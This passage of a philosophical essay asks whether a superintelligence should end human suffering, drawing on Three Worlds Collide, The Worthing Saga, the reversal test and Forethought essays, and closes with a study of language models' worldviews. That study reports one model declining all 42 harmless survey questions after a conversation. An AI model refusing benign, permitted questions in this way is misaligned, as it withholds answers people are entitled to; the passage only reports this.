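Yudkowsky tests these ideas in *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he published online in 2009, soon after *Serious Stories*. He says he wrote it to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct, and that it was popular and controversial.

The crew of a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their conscious children, who take days to die, and consider this the highest moral good. The crew are horrified. The Superhappies, who are far more advanced and live in almost constant pleasure, are just as horrified that humans let their children suffer.

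The Superhappies propose a compromise in *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter before the endings. Humans must give up "bodily pain, embarrassment, and romantic troubles". In return, the Superhappies will learn to enjoy art, humour and more complex pleasures. The Babyeaters must eat their young before the young become conscious, and the other two species will start eating unconscious infants too, to compensate them. The Superhappies expect to have to impose this on the Babyeaters by force, and the human crew don't believe they can refuse either.

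Most of the pains that humans would lose are ones that Yudkowsky's path of courage would keep. The humans in the story already seem to live in a gentle world. When their colony's president is furious with the crew, she threatens to have them tickled until the last sun grows cold. So the choice is roughly between Yudkowsky's path and Pearce's, although Pearce, unlike the aliens, wouldn't force anyone to change or ask anyone to eat infants.

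Yudkowsky wrote two endings:

- **Last Tears**, the "Normal Ending". The commander, Akon, accepts. A quarter of his crew kill themselves when they hear the terms, and on Earth many parents kill their children as well. When the aliens arrive, Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time, weeps, and lives happily ever after.
- **Sacrificial Fire**, the "True Ending". An officer known as the Confessor stuns Akon and takes the ship back to the colony. The crew blow up its star, which cuts the aliens off from Earth and the rest of humanity. The colony has fifteen billion people, and there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the children. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

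Yudkowsky explains in the comments on *Three Worlds Decide* that he borrowed the labels from visual novels, a kind of interactive story, and that the second ending would become the True one only if a reader suggested it in time. The labels therefore don't show which choice is right.

Many readers preferred the Normal Ending. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* explains why the usual objection to endless pleasure doesn't apply to the Superhappies. Unlike rats pressing a lever for pleasure, they have friends, make new things, and travel across space to meet strangers. The choice is more between a dissatisfied Socrates and a satisfied Archimedes than between Socrates and a satisfied pig.

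That is a good answer to people who think a painless life must be empty. It doesn't answer those who object to the use of force or to eating infants, and either objection would be reason enough to refuse. So readers can side with the Confessor without believing that humans need pain. If they do think that keeping heartbreak and embarrassment was worth the lives of most of the colony, they have to explain why those people should have died for it. The Confessor didn't ask them, and Akon didn't ask the people of Earth before he accepted.

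The worst things in the Normal Ending happen before the aliens change anybody. People kill themselves and their children because they are afraid of becoming something else. Akon understands the fear but points out that death is a much bigger change, and that the children wouldn't have been so afraid of a world without pain. Their parents decided for them, just as the parents in a danger zone would decide for theirs.

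The best argument for keeping some pain comes from the ship's engineer in the True Ending. He has just helped destroy his home planet and has a few minutes to live. A crewmate suggests that the Confessor could stun him so he wouldn't have to feel it. He refuses, "Because if hurting is that much of a crime, then the Superhappies are right." His anguish is a fitting response to what he has done, he chooses to feel it, and it harms nobody else. Pearce's rule against involuntary suffering would allow it.

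One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested a compromise that would protect both the engineer and the children. The Superhappies could turn off pain by default and let people turn it back on if they decided it was worth having. They would first have to solve problems such as how a child without distress would become attached to her parents and learn to keep away from fires. But adults who wanted heartbreak could still have it, and nobody would have to blow up a star. Neither Akon nor the Confessor proposes this to the aliens.

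## What should a superintelligence conclude about ending suffering?

Unlike the Superhappies, who never doubt that ending pain is right, the telepaths in Orson Scott Card's *The Worthing Saga* ended it long ago and change their minds. The book's main novel first appeared in 1983 as *The Worthing Chronicle*, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Card, Orson Scott* ranks among Card's finest works. The telepaths, descendants of a starship pilot named Jason Worthing, have watched over every inhabited planet for centuries, healing injuries at once and calming anger before it turns to violence. People die only of old age, and the telepaths alter the memories of the bereaved so that a fresh death feels long past.

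In *The Worthing Saga*, according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Jason convinces his descendants that pain defines people and that nobody can make progress without it. They decide that they have enslaved humanity, and they kill themselves. Smith adds in *Sacred Sci-Fi* that the descendants have come to think their supervision takes all the meaning out of life and compromises free will.

The first chapter, which AbeBooks reprints, describes what this does to one village. A small girl wakes in the night screaming that her grandmother is dead. Her family remember burying the old woman long ago, but her body is in bed, not yet cold. The girl's father, who has never hurt anyone, throws his wife aside in grief, and she hits her head on a table. By noon most of the villagers have injured themselves, because they have never had to be careful.

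The guardians gave up on a painless world, but they had done much more than relieve pain. They took away the family's knowledge that the grandmother had just died, and they controlled the father's temper so fully that he never learned to control it himself. A superintelligence could spare him agony without altering his memory or making his choices for him. The guardians also ended their protection without asking anyone, just as they had run it, and because they are now dead, nobody can ask them to come back. They could instead have explained themselves, given people back their memories, and let each village decide how much help to keep.

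Stipock, a character in *The Worthing Saga*, says that trying to eliminate pain from your life will "destroy all hope of pleasure too". SFFaudio's review of the audiobook treats this as the main theme, and Smith connects it with the Mormon principle of "opposition in all things", which Card grew up with. Jo Cameron's cheerful life counts against the idea that pleasure depends on contrast with pain, but the guardians' worry about meaning is harder to dismiss.

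### The best case on each side

The best case for leaving some suffering in place is that ending it might destroy something valuable, which could be true even if suffering doesn't usually improve people. Everything people have valued, from friendship to music, arose among creatures that could suffer. Some of it may depend on suffering in ways nobody has discovered, since nobody has studied a population that grew up without pain. If a superintelligence ended suffering and something valuable did disappear, the people who had lost it might not notice. The mistake could affect everyone who lived afterwards, so a careful superintelligence might prefer to leave people with the pains they can bear.

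The best case for ending suffering starts with a particular person, such as a woman who has a cluster headache tonight. Cluster headaches are among the most painful conditions known. The pain is terrible for her now, whatever she may make of it later, and she would stop it if she could. People have excuses for not helping her, such as not knowing how, being far away or having other patients. A superintelligence that could stop her headache without making anyone worse off would have none of these excuses, so it would need a positive reason to let the headache continue.

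These two cases are more compatible than they seem. Caution about losing something unknown is a reason to keep some pain, but hardly cluster headaches. The main disagreement is over whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to change how much people suffer or on those who want to leave it alone.

### Would more suffering be better?

In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky wonders whether there is any reason not to end all pain, apart from "status quo bias and a handful of worn rationalizations". Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) illustrates it with a survey of electricity customers in California. Some had a reliable supply, and others had frequent cuts but paid less. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the first group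 and 58% of the second chose to keep what they had. Under 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias, which they apply mainly to raising human intelligence. Applied to suffering, it goes like this:

1. Someone believes that reducing suffering would make the world worse overall.
2. Ask her whether increasing it would make the world better.
3. If she says no, she must think that the present amount is about right, so that a small change in either direction would do harm.
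4. Very few of the possible amounts could be the best one, so she needs to explain why we happen to be living with it. If she can't, she may only be used to it.

Most people who say a painless world would be shallow would fail at the third step, because they don't propose banning anaesthetics or bringing back smallpox. Bostrom and Ord found the same pattern in a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but it didn't want to shorten anybody's life.

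She might answer that evolution has already found the right amount of pain. Bostrom and Ord accept this sort of answer for the size of the human heart, because people with hearts of the wrong size tended to die. But pain spread because it helped animals survive and leave offspring, and no process has ever adjusted suffering to produce meaning. Pain also evolved in a world without medicine. It once made people rest a broken leg, but it is much less useful when the leg is in plaster, and it doesn't protect a man dying of bone cancer from anything.

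She might point instead to the disruption of changing over. Bostrom and Ord think this could justify the United States in keeping feet and pounds, even if metric units are better. But people would go through the disruption only once and benefit from then on. They could also limit it by changing slowly, which the guardians failed to do when they made the opposite change. Or she might worry that people without agony would no longer be the same people, so ending it wouldn't benefit anyone who exists now. Bostrom and Ord answer a similar worry about intelligence by noting that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think growing up is bad for them.

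A better answer is that suffering is not a single quantity. William James might have said that the holidaymakers at Chautauqua had too little hardship and that miners had too much. That view passes the test, since it treats neither group's situation as ideal. But it doesn't justify leaving people in agony, because they already have too much hardship.

Bostrom and Ord describe a second test, which can be adapted to pain. Imagine that a virus doubles the intensity of everyone's pain. Doctors can't cure it, but they find a permanent treatment that halves pain, bringing it back to today's level. Decades later the virus dies out, and pain will fall to half of today's level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would think a government should spread the virus again to prevent this. Yet letting pain fall would leave people with exactly as much pain as if doctors halved ours today.

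Halving pain ten times would reduce it to less than a thousandth of its present intensity, and at some point people might reasonably object, because a cook, for example, has to notice that a pan is hot. The tests therefore support a large reduction much more strongly than complete abolition. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their original test is less decisive about very large changes, because the best amount is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof.

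### Explaining it to the person in pain

Even if the world's suffering produced a great deal of meaning, the people who suffered would often not be the ones who got it. The soul-making argument has the same problem.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injuries won't get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they must free him immediately, however many people are watching. On his theory, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Jones has a very strong objection to waiting, while each viewer has only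 a weak objection to missing part of the match. The viewers' objections don't add up to one that outweighs his, even if there are millions of them.

Many philosophers think the numbers should count for more than this. Governments build motorways knowing that some drivers will die on them, and almost everyone accepts this for the sake of convenience. But the drivers also benefit from the motorway, each faces only a small risk, and nobody knows in advance who will be killed. A superintelligence that could prevent each case of agony would probably know whose it was, just as the staff at the station can see Jones.

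If the person who suffers is also the one who will benefit, the superintelligence can ask her whether she accepts the suffering. If she agrees, she is a volunteer. If she refuses, then to override her it would have to believe that she is wrong about her own good, as parents do when they hold down a screaming toddler for a vaccination. Parents can defend this because the pain is brief, the benefit is large, and they have no gentler way to protect the child, but a superintelligence would usually have a gentler way.

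A superintelligence could give some people in mild pain a good explanation for not ending it. A man whose girlfriend has left him may well accept that being sad is better than feeling nothing, and he might refuse an offer to take the sadness away. It is much harder to imagine what anyone could say to a woman who is being tortured. Telling her that other people's lives have more depth because such things happen would be an insult.

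### A decision with numbers

A superintelligence might still be unsure what meaning depends on. Philosophers use the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about what is valuable. One common way to handle it is to give each view a probability, score each policy as if each view in turn were true, and average the scores, weighted by those probabilities.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how the arrival of superintelligence could go well, defines such scores using gambles. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the best future people could realistically reach scores 100. A future then scores 40 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of that best future and a 60% chance of extinction. The scores below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

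| Policy | If meaning needs no pain | If meaning needs only mild pain | If meaning needs agony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave suffering as it is | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| End agony only | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| End all pain | 100 | 40 | 20 |

Ending agony is a great improvement unless meaning depends on it, in which case people are left comfortable but with rather empty lives. Ending all pain gains another 10 points if meaning needs no pain, and loses 50 if it needs a little. The best policy depends on how likely each view is:

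| Probability that meaning needs agony | Probability that it needs only mild pain | Probability that it needs no pain | Leave as it is | End agony only | End all pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 50 | 86.5 | **93** |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 50 | **86.5** | 69 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | **50** | 48 | 40 |

With these scores, leaving suffering as it is beats ending agony only if the probability that meaning needs agony is above about 57%. Little evidence supports that much confidence. Studies of people before and after misfortunes have found hardly any overall growth and no clear gain in meaning. The choice between ending agony and ending all pain is much closer. If there is a 5% chance that meaning needs agony, ending all pain is best only if the chance that meaning needs mild pain is below about 16%, and someone worried about losing heartbreak could easily put that chance higher.

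A defender of suffering could say that 20 is far too high a score for a world without meaning. If it scored 0, the threshold would fall from 57% to 44%. If it scored −1,000, a probability of just under 4% would be enough to justify leaving agony in place. But that score means that comfortable, empty lives would be enormously worse than extinction, and few people think that even about the citizens in *Brave New World*. Anyone willing to use numbers that large should also consider using them for agony.

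If a future's score is the average for the people in it, the 50 in the top row could also mean that nine people in ten have lives worth 60 and one in ten has a life worth −40, which is worse than no life at all. A higher average wouldn't give that tenth person a reason why she should be the one to suffer.

### Which mistake could people undo?

The calculation so far treats every choice as final, but if ending agony turned out to be a mistake, a superintelligence could give it back to anyone who wanted it. Wrongly leaving agony in place could not be fully corrected, because the superintelligence could do nothing for the people who had already gone through it, many of whom would be dead.

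This changes the numbers considerably. Suppose meaning needs agony, and people discover this 50 years after ending it. If enough of them volunteer to bring it back into their lives, the future's score rises from 20 to 50, and its average over a thousand years is 48.5. Ending agony would then be the better policy unless the probability that meaning needs agony exceeded about 96%.

A strong reply is that people raised without pain may never want it back. Like Yudkowsky's imagined child who wants to cure heartbreak, they might see all pain as "a pointless hangover to wake up from". If meaning had disappeared along with pain, they might lack the experience needed to notice. The superintelligence could keep its offer to restore pain open for a million years without anybody accepting. Ending agony would then be irreversible in practice, and the threshold would fall back to 57%.

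That is still a high threshold. The reply also applies to keeping pain, because people who grow up with pain learn to defend it, much as the Californians preferred whichever electricity supply they were used to. People who had lost only agony would still know toothache, disappointment and grief, so they could form some idea of what they were missing.

The reply is a much stronger objection to ending all pain than to ending only agony. If people could be relied on to bring back mild pain within 50 years of finding that they needed it, ending all pain would be the best policy even if there was a 75% chance that meaning depends on mild pain. If they would never bring it back, ending all pain would be the best policy only if that chance was no higher than 16%. So a superintelligence could end agony with fairly little worry, but before ending mild pain too, it would need to know whether people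 would really be able to change their minds.

To help people judge whether they need pain, a superintelligence could offer a life without suffering to adults first, since they would remember their old lives and could compare. It could also protect communities that chose to keep ordinary pain, so that people elsewhere could visit them and argue with them. If people who were free to criticise their own society looked carefully at both ways of living and never chose pain, that would be some evidence that they didn't need it. It would be much weaker evidence if someone had conditioned them to be satisfied, as the World State does in *Brave New World*.

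### How a good future could still go wrong

Forethought gives a reason to take this trouble. Its essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live more or less as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering. Forethought argues that even this world might achieve only a small part of what was possible, because of a single flaw that its people might not recognise. Past societies had such flaws. Many slaveholders saw nothing wrong with slavery, and Forethought notes that even the victims of an injustice have not always seen it as one.

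The essay suggests thinking of a future's value as many factors multiplied together rather than added. If there are ten factors, such as freedom, knowledge and the treatment of animals, a future that scores 90% on every one has only about 35% of the possible value (0.9¹⁰). A future that scores 100% on nine and 10% on the other has only 10%. Under this model, a society could get almost everything right and still miss most of the possible value. People who think the goods of life can make up for one another will reject the model.

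Forethought's list of possible flaws includes outcomes that each side of the argument about pain fears. People might fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, which would be a disaster if achievement and friendship matter in themselves. If only the quality of experience matters, filling it with rich, striving lives would waste resources that could have produced far more happiness. People might also let some suffering continue out of respect for autonomy, which would be a terrible mistake if suffering matters much more than they think. The essay supports neither side, but it gives a good reason not to let anyone's present theory of meaning settle the matter permanently.

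Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming instead for a viatopia, a state of society that is on course for an excellent future without having decided what that future is. The essay compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. It points out that thinkers since Plato have designed perfect societies that look dreadful to later generations, and argues that ours probably would too. It also rejects fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to choose between them. It recommends keeping a wide range of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

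This advice doesn't justify a superintelligence leaving all suffering alone until people have finished reflecting. The woman with the cluster headache would have to suffer through the debate, and she could hardly take part in it. Agony also leaves people with fewer options, since it damages some permanently and drives others to suicide. Ending it would let more people join the reflection that Forethought wants.

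A superintelligence that followed this reasoning would end agony quickly, except for any adult who clearly and repeatedly asked to keep the capacity for it. It would offer adults relief from milder pain, but it would hesitate to change what children can feel until people understood how this affected their attachments to others. Unlike Card's guardians, it would tell people what it was doing and leave their memories alone. It would also have to be open to discovering that its conclusions were wrong.

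### What language models say about life and suffering

Present-day AI models will give opinions on such questions when asked. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) reports the answers of eight models from six companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to two psychological surveys. One question asked whether human life, with all its suffering and joy, is on balance something to affirm and celebrate or something to endure and accept. All eight chose to affirm it.

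The models' answers were more negative about the world than about life. On a standard questionnaire, they rated the world as less good and less safe on average than a sample of 5,171 people did, though Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average. The lower ratings may come from the later stages of training, in which companies teach a model to be helpful and to avoid harm. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that the version with this training rated the world's goodness and safety significantly lower than the version without it, which gave ratings similar to people's. They suggest that a model trained to look out for harm may come to describe the world as more harmful, but they compared only one pair of models.

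A superintelligence might reason quite differently from these models, and their answers wouldn't help it much. The survey question about life let them answer only that life is fundamentally worthwhile or that the best anyone can do is accept and endure it. A person who loves life and wants to abolish suffering would have to choose the first answer, and so would a person who thinks suffering gives life its meaning. The survey also has no human norms, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually optimistic.

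The eight matching answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the models learned from much of the same text. Their answers to other questions changed easily. When the researchers told the models they were philosophers, some of the largest changes were in their answers about whether misfortune is deserved, falls mainly on people who don't deserve it, or is random. After a long conversation between two copies of the same model, the models tended to rate the world as better and safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 survey questions when it had no prior conversation, but after one of these conversations it declined them all, saying it had no grounds for taking confident positions on such contested questions.
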